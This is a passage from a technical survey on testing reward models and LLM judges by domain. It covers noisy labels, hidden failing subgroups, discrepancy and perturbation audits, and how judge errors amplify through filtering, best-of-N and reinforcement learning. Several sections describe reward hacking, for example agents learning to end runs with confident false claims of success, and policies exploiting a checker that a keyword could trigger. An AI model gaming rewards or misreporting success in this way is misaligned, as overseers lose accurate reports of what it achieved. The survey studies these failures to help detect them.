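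The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In an example with simulated data, Arawjo compares two versions of a feedback tool on 60 practice interviews. The judge gives higher scores to longer text and shows almost no difference between the versions (−0.08 points out of 25). Its agreement with the human scores looks excellent at 0.83, where 1 is perfect. After correction with 15 human scores per version, the version with shorter text leads by 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5. If runs on one platform are longer, a judge that gives longer runs higher scores could distort a comparison between domains in the same way.

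Human labels are most useful where machine predictions are uncertain. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) selects those items for human labelling more often, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. The method also chooses which of several machine predictors to pay for on each item.

### Wrong and disputed reference labels

More test items make an interval narrower, but they don't correct the labels. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts with true accuracy a, and a share e of the reference labels is wrong independently of the judge's errors, then

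measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge with a true accuracy of 90% would score 86% in a domain with 5% wrong labels and 74% in one with 20%, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the labels. If the judge and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the measured accuracy will instead be too high. Having other people relabel a sample from each domain gives a rough estimate of the share of wrong labels.

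Sometimes annotators disagree because they judge by different standards. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Across four qualities, such as coherence and relevance, the judge's correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and from 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

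The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either. The experts' average predicted the crowd ratings no better than the judge did, and a judge 64 times as large agreed more with the experts (0.55, up from 0.13) but still had near-zero agreement with the crowd.

The experts and crowd workers seem to have responded to different things. Differences between the 16 summarisation systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in expert ratings but almost none in the crowd ratings, which depended more on the source article. The expert ratings are therefore the better choice here for ranking summarisation systems. It isn't clear that expertise caused the difference, though, because the experts also did a second round in which they could see each other's first scores. Careful review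 by one panel, as in OSReward, can remove mistakes but can't show whether another panel would apply a different standard.

The rule for combining annotators' judgments also affects measured agreement. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 they compared, agreement rates between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%. In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

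That study, *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), asked four medical experts to compare 246 pairs of summaries and choose the first, the second or a tie. All the experts agreed on only 19.2% of pairs, so matching at least one of them is easy. If all four judged every pair, a random choice among the three options would match at least one expert a third of the time when they were unanimous and at least two-thirds of the time otherwise, which comes to at least 60% overall. The 83% should be compared with that figure, and the same judge would look better in a domain where experts disagree more.

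## Finding failing groups that no domain label marks

Larger samples and better reference labels make a named domain's score more accurate, but they can't reveal a hidden subgroup, a group of cases that no label marks. Researchers in medical imaging described this problem before developers of reward models began working on it, and their best-known example concerns collapsed lungs.

### Chest drains and hidden stratification

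In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied a neural network that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with earlier published results. This means the network had about an 87% chance of scoring a random image with pneumothorax higher than a random image without it.

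A radiologist then looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Labelling the test images for drains revealed a large gap:

| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

The network did worse on patients without a drain, probably because it had partly learned to recognise the drain itself. These patients most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and patients with a drain are already receiving treatment. The three AUC figures may not be exactly comparable, since an 80/20 mix of 0.94 and 0.77 gives 0.91 rather than 0.87, but that discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the two groups.

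Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A judge of computer-using agents could fail in the same way. If most failed runs end with the agent reporting a problem, a judge that relies on such reports will reject most failures but accept nearly every run in which the agent wrongly reports success.

An expert can sometimes find these groups by listing likely subtypes in advance and labelling the test cases for each. Labelling subtypes showed that a hip-fracture detector caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. However, this method only finds subtypes the expert thinks of. Reading through errors can reveal a group nobody expected, as it did with the drains, but a reader may overlook a rare one. *Beyond Metadata*, a 2026 paper on medical imaging, notes that clinically relevant failures often don't match the metadata developers have.

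### Clustering the cases

An algorithm can do part of this work by representing each case as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouping cases with similar embeddings. The tester then compares error rates between the groups.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this by running k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, on the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 84% of the pneumothorax images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the drains. The same method didn't help on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where images with metal implants were easy for the network but about as common in the high-error cluster (29%) as in the low-error one (26%).

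Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, used clustering to study four judges that decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They had 20,646 human judgments on 97 queries. They embedded each query and passage together, clustered the embeddings without using the verdicts, and compared the judges with the human labels inside each cluster. They then flagged queries for which agreement varied widely between clusters.

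Many of the flagged queries asked for definitions. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, the judges rejected passages about coverage of two types of breathing machine, but people accepted them. For the query "nonconformity in earth science", the judges confused the geological term with social nonconformity. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer models may not make these particular mistakes.

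Some flagged queries could also be false alarms. The main flagging rule uses the gap between a query's highest and lowest cluster agreement, regardless of how many passages each cluster holds. Suppose a judge has an 85% chance of agreeing with people on every passage, and a query's passages fall into six clusters of five. There is a 63% chance that at least one cluster will show perfect agreement and another 60% or less.

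*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks by which language models fail them, then tests whether the clusters are real by shuffling each model's results across tasks 1,000 times. The clusters were much more distinct in the real data than in the shuffled data. But the test keeps the original clusters when it shuffles the results. Clustering algorithms fit clusters to any data, including noise, so the original clusters would look worse on shuffled data even if no real groups existed. A fairer test would cluster each shuffled dataset again.

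Sorting errors by metadata is simpler. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) uses GPT-4o to sort 913 errors by cause. The errors come from a model that uses what a person has written to predict which of two statements they will prefer. Too little text from the person accounted for 73% of the errors in a dataset from Bowling Green but only 6% in another. Asking people to write more could fix that problem, but a better model can't.

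These figures are shares of errors, not error rates. If three-quarters of all the Bowling Green cases had too little text, a 73% share of the errors would not indicate a weakness on those cases. To find each group's error rate, the tester has to count its correct verdicts as well as its wrong ones.

Clustering also misses groups that the embedding doesn't separate. As *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, neural networks learn to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to their task. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) clusters a reward model's internal representations to see which features it relies on, but this also misses groups that differ only in a feature the model has failed to learn. If a reward model ignores whether a drug dose is in milligrams or micrograms, the right and wrong answers may end up in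 the same cluster.

### Finding pairs on which reward models disagree

Clustering takes little computation, but a tester has to label every case to know the error rates. The tester can reduce this work by labeling only the pairs of answers on which two reward models disagree. If one answer in such a pair is clearly better, one of the models must be wrong.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, took 1,000 prompts and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every answer. The researchers rescaled each reward model's scores so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. For reward models A and B and answers a₁ and a₂, the disagreement is

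D = |[s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)]|

If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.4, and reward model B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, D is 0.8. For each pair of reward models, the researchers kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest D. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in each pair, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking. This took 450 verdicts, compared with 10,000 for judging every possible pair of answers.

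| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% |
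| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

The last-place model agreed with the judge on only a quarter of these pairs, even though it has the highest total score in the 2025 RewardBench 2 results.

When two reward models choose different answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average rate of agreement on these selected pairs has to be close to 50%. The ten rates average 49.9%. The average would still be about 50% even if all ten models were right on 98% of ordinary pairs, so a model that agrees with the judge on only a quarter of the selected pairs isn't necessarily wrong on three-quarters of ordinary answers.

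The ranking seems fairly stable, since five runs with different prompts and answers gave nearly the same order. Claude also agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 selected pairs. It is less clear what the ranking measures. In one example, two answers explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, and a Skywork model preferred the shorter one while the judge preferred the fuller one. Luo and colleagues treat this as a length bias, but it could also be a difference in taste.

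In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 judges compared pairs of responses selected for disagreement. They agreed on the overall winner only 49.8% of the time but on individual qualities 84.3% of the time, which suggests that they often gave those qualities different weights. But when judges chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so some of those disagreements probably involve real mistakes.

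The rescaling could also affect the ranking, because one extremely low score would squeeze a reward model's other scores together. The largest disagreements would then mostly occur on pairs where the other model has a strong preference, and strong preferences are probably more often right.

A more basic objection is that this method can't find errors that the reward models share. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors when grading answers to riddles from different cultures. If each made 90 errors, their disagreements would reveal only about 30 of each judge's errors. Adding more models may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine judges whose errors were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

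A tester can reduce this problem by comparing reward models that have different base models and training data, and by having people label a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree. If the models are all wrong on 5% of the pairs they agree on, a sample of 200 should contain about ten of these shared errors.

The method also produces individual pairs, and a person still has to work out what they have in common. Luo and colleagues describe three patterns from five examples. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates this step by having a language model propose reasons for a reward model's scores, then keeping those that pass a test with edited answers. From 50 pairs it identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

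### Changing the input and measuring the effect

A tester can also start by editing answers, changing one property of the input and checking whether the reward model's judgment gets worse. This needs no new human labels if the better answer stays better after the change.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of change to pairs from RM-Bench. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the answers, for example through synonyms, translation or Markdown formatting. For each pair, they calculated the probability that the reward model assigns to the correct answer being better, before and after the change. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 counts as a loss of 0.20, even though the model still ranks the answers correctly.

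They then tested whether the average loss could be due to chance. If a change has no systematic effect, a loss of confidence should be as likely as an equal gain. The test therefore gives each difference a random plus or minus sign, repeats this many times, and counts how often the average loss is at least as large as the observed one. If there were five pairs and confidence fell on all five, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns would give an average loss that large, so the p-value would be about 3%. A further correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

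On chat prompts, at least one change significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models tested. Translation affected all 22, synonyms 20 and typing errors 11. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B failed six of the ten tests, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B passed them all. These results are consistent with the disagreement ranking, which makes it less likely that the ranking is only a matter of taste.

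A model can pass the test even when a change affects its judgment, because the test detects only losses. For example, the Skywork V2 model became considerably more confident when the answers were longer or had Markdown formatting, which also shows that style affects its judgment.

Across the whole benchmark, reward models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. FsfairX, for example, did very well on code but was vulnerable on safety. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains but brittle in subjective ones.

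A less encouraging explanation for part of this contrast may be that the reward model is guessing. A model that guesses assigns about 50% to each answer, so its confidence can't fall much. When RM-Bench came out, its top-ranked model was right on only about 30% of hard comparisons in mathematics and code. Testers should therefore report accuracy before the change alongside the loss of confidence.

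Some of the changes may also affect which answer is better. Zang and colleagues first describe the rewritten answers as semantically equivalent, but later say that synonyms and translation alter the "semantic core" of the response. If so, lower confidence could be justified. People should check a sample of the edited pairs before treating a loss as an error.

The losses predicted results in training. Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one chatbot on clean data and another on perturbed data. As risk rose, the chatbot trained on perturbed data tended to beat the one trained on clean data less often (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing models from both extremes probably makes this relationship look stronger than it would be among typical models.

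A fixed list of ten changes can only reveal the weaknesses those changes test. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead used a language model to examine answers and their scores and suggest features that the reward model might score highly. Other language models then added or removed each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored answers with it higher but Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred answers without it.

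On political questions, the same Skywork V2 model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between every word. On questions about made-up events, it gave higher scores to answers with invented details, which raised scores by 2.52 on average.

Some preferences appeared in only one kind of prompt. Putting an answer into list form changed its score by 0.02 on average across a broad mix of prompts but raised it by 2.30 on how-to questions, so testing only on the broad mix would have missed this preference.

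The search can still miss features that are absent from the sampled answers. It found the preference for triple spaces only because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. The judge's verdicts were the main expense, which is why the study covers only one family of reward models.

### Generating answers that a reward model misjudges

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate failures directly. To find good answers that score too low, they start with a policy that follows human preferences. At each step, they take the policy's five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and choose one that gives the partial answer a low score, with an adjustment intended to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that score too high, they use a second policy trained on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the score.

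A failure is valid if the new answer is still clearly good or clearly bad and the reward model ranks it wrongly against the opposite answer from the original pair. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 assessed whether the new answers were still clearly good or clearly bad.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested this method on two datasets of safety preferences, using 512 test pairs from each. The method was better at finding good answers that the reward model scored too low than random edits or prompting a language model to change named attributes. It had no advantage in finding bad answers that the reward model scored too high, and it missed some of them. When it considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more failures, but the text was less readable.

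The method doesn't need a list of suspected weaknesses, but it takes a lot of computation. Scoring five options for each token of a 200-token answer means running the reward model about 1,000 times. The method also finds examples without explaining them, so a tester still has to look for what they have in common.

The main objection is that these answers may never occur in real use. In one published example, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. The reward model gives −1.21 to a refusal full of misspellings and random capitals, and 2.08 to an answer that describes the attack. This ranking is clearly wrong, but a normal chatbot would rarely write such a refusal. The example also raises doubts about the data, because the answer labelled as preferred describes an attack too.

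Adding the failures to the training data seems to help with other unusual inputs. The conference version of the paper (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. But the tests used artificial changes, such as misspelled or repeated harmful words, so they don't measure how often the failures occur in practice.

### Confirming a suspected group

Searching many groups produces false alarms, as testing many named domains does, so the tester should score new cases from any group suspected of failing.

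To collect new cases, the tester needs a description that people can apply without knowing the verdict, such as "queries that ask for a definition". The tester can still test a cluster that has no clear description if its boundaries stay fixed and a program assigns the new cases to it.

Wang and colleagues tested 17 suspected biases this way. The candidates came from a search over 20 topics and had already passed a check on held-out data. On another unseen test set, the reward model's preference was statistically significant for 13 of the 17, and for ten of those the judge significantly preferred the opposite. The seven candidates that didn't meet both conditions aren't necessarily false alarms, because the final test was stricter.

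Tests on fresh data can confirm that a reward model has a preference without showing that the preference is a fault. One of the ten confirmed biases is a preference for suggesting professional mental health support to users distressed by a conspiracy theory. Claude preferred responses without this suggestion, but many people might not. Human reviewers should decide whether such preferences are faults.

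The tester can also estimate how often a failure occurs by searching real answers for it. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen answers contains it, its true frequency is probably below 0.1%. That may be rare enough to ignore when the reward model only evaluates finished answers, but reinforcement learning can make the failure more common. With β equal to 1, an error that adds five points to an answer's score could rise from one answer in ten thousand to about 1.5%, or from one in a million to about 0.015%. A search of 3,000 answers before training would probably find no examples in either case, so the tester should repeat the search on the policy's new answers during training.

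## Working out what a weak domain does to the trained model

Once testing reveals a weak domain, the developer has to estimate how much harm it will do. The attempts that a judge accepts are a good place to start, because the policy learns to repeat those.

### How many accepted attempts truly succeeded

A judge's precision is the share of its accepted attempts that truly succeeded. If s is the agent's success rate, S is the judge's success recall and F is its failure recall, then

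precision = sS / [sS + (1 − s)(1 − F)]

The top of the fraction counts the successes that the judge accepts, and the bottom adds the failures that it accepts by mistake.

On the full OSReward set, 43% of runs succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the successes and rejected 88.9% of the failures. Out of 1,000 such runs, it would accept 392 of the 430 successes and 63 of the 570 failures, for a precision of 86%. On the hard cases, 30% of runs succeeded, and it accepted 69.8% of the successes and rejected 69.7% of the failures. It accepted 60 successes and 60 failures, for a precision of 50%.

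Part of this drop comes from the larger share of failures. With the full-set recalls and a 30% success rate, precision would be 78%. The rest of the drop, from 78% to 50%, comes from the judge's lower recalls on these runs.

Accuracy is a poor guide to precision, as three judges' results on the hard cases show:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
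| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 60 of 86 | 60 of 198 | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 26 of 86 | 45 of 198 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 78 of 86 | 137 of 198 | 36% |

GPT-5.2 is strict and Gemini 2.5 Flash is lenient. Their accuracy differs by 14 points, but the runs they accept succeed at about the same low rate, only slightly above the 30% that accepting runs at random would give.

A developer needs the success rate and both recalls for the weak domain, not the full set. Suppose a new agent completes 10% of its Windows tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8's full-set recalls, the formula gives a precision of 48%. If the judge does as badly on Windows as it did on the hard cases, the true precision is 20%. Acceptances are least reliable when successes are rare, so rewards tend to be most misleading early in training, when the policy has the most to learn.

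### What filtering and reinforcement learning reinforce

In data filtering, the policy learns to imitate accepted runs, including the failures among them. Suppose a developer filters 10,000 runs, of which 1,000 are on Windows. If Claude Opus 4.8 performs as well on the Windows runs as it did on the hard cases, and as well on the rest as it did on the full set, 83% of all accepted runs will be real successes, but only half of the accepted Windows runs will be.

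Filtering at 50% precision could still help at first, because the agent succeeded on only 30% of the Windows runs before filtering. But every failure left in the filtered data is one that the judge accepted. If the policy imitated that data perfectly and the judge gave consistent verdicts, the judge would accept all of the policy's Windows runs in the next round, although half of them had failed. Measured success would be 100%, and further filtering with the same judge would remove none of the failures.

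Reinforcement learning also uses the rejections. A common method generates several attempts at the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the judge's errors are random, a success earns an average reward of S and a failure earns 1 − F. The difference between them is

J = S + F − 1

J is also twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and reports that random errors mostly just slow learning, with the speed roughly proportional to J, as long as J is above zero. On the hard cases, J is 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.08 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 would be about equally bad at filtering data, but if the errors were random, Gemini would give a reinforcement learning algorithm nearly three times as strong a signal.

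False successes are probably systematic. An agent can learn to end every run with a confident claim of success, which is easier than completing the task if the judge tends to believe such claims. Sun and colleagues estimate that even a modest training run needs 51,200 judge calls. If a tenth of those were on Windows and the judge performed as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the hard cases, it would reward nearly 1,100 failed Windows runs, even if the agent didn't learn to produce more false successes.

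One experiment in the review shows that the harm from a checker's error depends heavily on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker they had altered to accept any answer containing a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the share of problems the model actually solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a version in which the feature worked only half the time.

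Reward errors seem to do less damage when the policy can't learn to trigger them. In another study in the review, weak tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20. The developer would have overestimated the improvement, but the policy didn't get worse.

Total reward can rise while the trained model gets worse in a weak domain. In this invented example, Windows tasks make up 10% of the training tasks, and the judge is inaccurate only on those tasks.

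| Invented example | Truly completed, before | Truly completed, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 30% | 15% | 40% | 90% |
| Other platforms | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| All tasks | 48% | 55.5% | 49% | 63% |

The overall reward rises by 14 points while the agent's success on Windows halves. True success over all tasks also rises, so even measuring it perfectly would not reveal the problem. The only sign of the problem in the reward is the jump on Windows from 40% to 90%, which a developer could easily mistake for the best result in the table.

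### How optimization amplifies a local error

Best-of-N selection makes rare errors more common because it looks for the highest score. If a fraction q of a policy's answers are wrong but score above every correct answer, the chance that the system selects one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^N

When q is 1%, this is 15% for 16 candidates and 47% for 64. On a test of ordinary pairs, the same flaw would lower the reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

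Selecting from more candidates also makes it more likely that a correct answer is among them, so the overall effect can be good or bad. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns as selection gets stronger. True quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) write that the pattern a domain follows depends on the highest scores of its right and wrong answers. The average scores matter most when there are two candidates, but the spread matters more when there are hundreds, because the system picks the candidate with the highest score.

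Two domains with the same accuracy on pairs can give opposite results under best-of-N sampling. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve in both domains. In the first domain, right answers score 0.78 points higher on average, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. In the second, right answers score 1 point higher on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The reward model ranks 71% of pairs correctly in each domain. As N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% in the first domain but eventually falls toward zero in the second.

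Yano and colleagues estimate where wrong answers catch up. If right and wrong answers have average scores μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, this happens at around

N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

For the second domain, the formula gives about 7 candidates, but this is only a rough approximation. If half of the answers are correct, the expected top scores cross at about 54 candidates.

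The same problem appears with real reward models. When Frick and colleagues let reward models choose from up to 32 answers, many of them chose worse programs on MBPP-Plus as the number of candidates grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance on school arithmetic rose and then fell. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that choosing from more candidates increasingly favoured those with overly optimistic scores.

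Training can amplify an error more than selection can, because the policy changes after every update. An answer that scores too high becomes more likely, so it appears more often in the next batch and gets rewarded again. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the damage tracked the product of how much extra reward the trick earned and how often the model used it before training.

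Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically, using a simplified policy and a single prompt. They show that some reward errors barely affect training:

- A wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the average score of the policy's current answers, because training makes such answers less likely anyway.
- An error on an answer the policy almost never gives has little effect within a limited training time.

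The second result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which an answer's frequency rose from one in a thousand to 13%, because that calculation describes the ideal end point of optimization, while the proof covers training for a fixed time. The proof applies only to answers rarer than a certain limit, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the proof offers little reassurance for long runs.

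Shang and colleagues also describe reward model errors that help training. If a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one, a policy can settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score can speed up learning. For the same reason, a moderately high score for a bad but common answer can delay learning, even if the best answer scores higher.

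In one experiment, each prompt contained two formatting rules. When each rule earned half the reward and one was much easier for the policy to follow, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both rules could teach the policy both.

### Policy results in separate domains

Few experiments train a policy and report its results by domain, and most of those change other things besides the reward model's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no training studies on judges of agents, so the harm that OSReward's judges would do in training is still an estimate.

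Gupta and Joshi describe a study that provides some evidence from medicine and science. In it, judges checked answers against lists of criteria. Measured against a panel of stronger models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science. When the researchers trained a policy with the weak judge in medicine, 39% of the judge's new credits were wrong at first, rising to 65% later. A strong judge showed no such trend.

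The 10.3% is the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits, whereas the 65% is the share of new credit that is undeserved. Although they measure different things, the rise during training suggests that a low error rate on a fixed test set can badly understate how much of a policy's apparent progress is false.

*RecoAtlas* (2026) trained shopping assistants to recommend sets of products in two domains. It compared a learned reward with direct feedback on whether the recommendations matched real customers' choices. The table shows the match rate in the domain used for training.

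| Domain | Before training | Direct feedback | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 1.11% | 1.30% | 1.95% |
| Musical instruments | 6.07% | 10.40% | 9.00% |

The learned reward worked better than direct feedback for clothing and worse for instruments. Matches are very rare in clothing, so direct feedback gives the policy little to learn from. Even an imperfect learned reward can be more useful there. A developer who tested only on clothing would probably choose the wrong reward for instruments.

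Training in one domain also affected performance in the other. The assistant trained on instruments with direct feedback reached 1.95% on clothing, as good as the best assistant trained on clothing. A policy can do well in a domain where its reward is poor if it learns the necessary skills elsewhere. This makes the harm from a weak domain harder to predict from the reward model alone.

*Beyond Pixels* (2026) tested distribution shift more directly, with simulated robot arms. On eight standard tasks, reward models that ranked behaviour better also led to faster learning. The researchers then changed the objects, their positions or the camera angle in two of the tasks, without retraining the reward models. Policies trained with the older types of reward model failed badly, while those trained with the paper's own method had high success rates. This shows that a shift can ruin training, but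 two tasks are too few to tell how often it does.

Damage can also be spread across individual problems instead of whole domains. In one study in *Checking the Checkers*, policies learned from rewards they generated themselves. Across three models, they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. The policies had become more consistent on problems they could already solve, which hid the losses.

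### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

The clearest example of a reward error spreading beyond its domain comes from a deployed product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose further with GPT-5.4.

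ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, had instructions to use language playfully. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of the habit. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words.

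OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. The parallel rise fits this explanation but doesn't rule out another cause that affected both conditions.

The company also describes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and developers then used some of those outputs as examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with "goblin" and "gremlin", and other common creature words included "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality.

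This case shows that a reward error in one domain can spread to others. It doesn't show that a low accuracy score in one domain harmed a model, because OpenAI reports no accuracy figure for the Nerdy reward. A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to responses mentioning goblins could still rank almost every pair correctly, since most pairs differ in more important ways. Because reward errors can spread, developers should check a trained policy in domains where they never applied the reward, as well as in the one where they did.

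### How well accuracy predicts training results

If errors in a reward model harm the policy, more accurate reward models should produce better policies. The evidence supports this for best-of-N selection but is mixed for training.

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose from 16 answers to prompts from seven benchmarks. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 predicted its average result on these benchmarks well, with a correlation of 0.87. Among the domain scores, mathematics was an especially good predictor for mathematics and coding tasks, and Factuality had the highest correlation overall. The Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven benchmarks tests those skills directly.

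They then used each of 17 reward models separately to train a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to around 60.

These figures don't show that differences between decent reward models are harmless. The policy's result is itself an average, which can hide a loss on one task. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which leaves out any damage that appeared later in training.

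The reward model's starting model mattered more than its benchmark score. Results dropped sharply when it differed from the policy's starting model, even if the reward model scored well. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tülu policy, although both derive from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

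Frick and colleagues used human votes to judge policies trained with different reward models. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the scores determined which answers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to prefer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine resulting policies and three models without this training. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Four of the nine policies rated slightly lower than the original, though by less than the margin of error.

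Accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings better than the other measures did. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's scores in its weakest categories instead of its average score. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak domain during training.

That is the most direct evidence that worst-domain scores matter, but it has two weaknesses. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, so the worst-domain score's advantage over the average could be due to chance. Also, direct preference optimization trained the policy on a fixed set of answers and did not search for new ones that the reward model overrated, so the experiment doesn't really test the proposed explanation.

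InternLM2-7B-Reward is a counterexample among the nine results. It did worse than guessing on MBPP-Plus, but the policy trained with it received the third-highest rating. Perhaps few voters asked for code or ran the code they received. A reward model's weakness in one domain can seriously harm the people who ask questions in that domain without affecting a rating that depends mostly on other people's questions.

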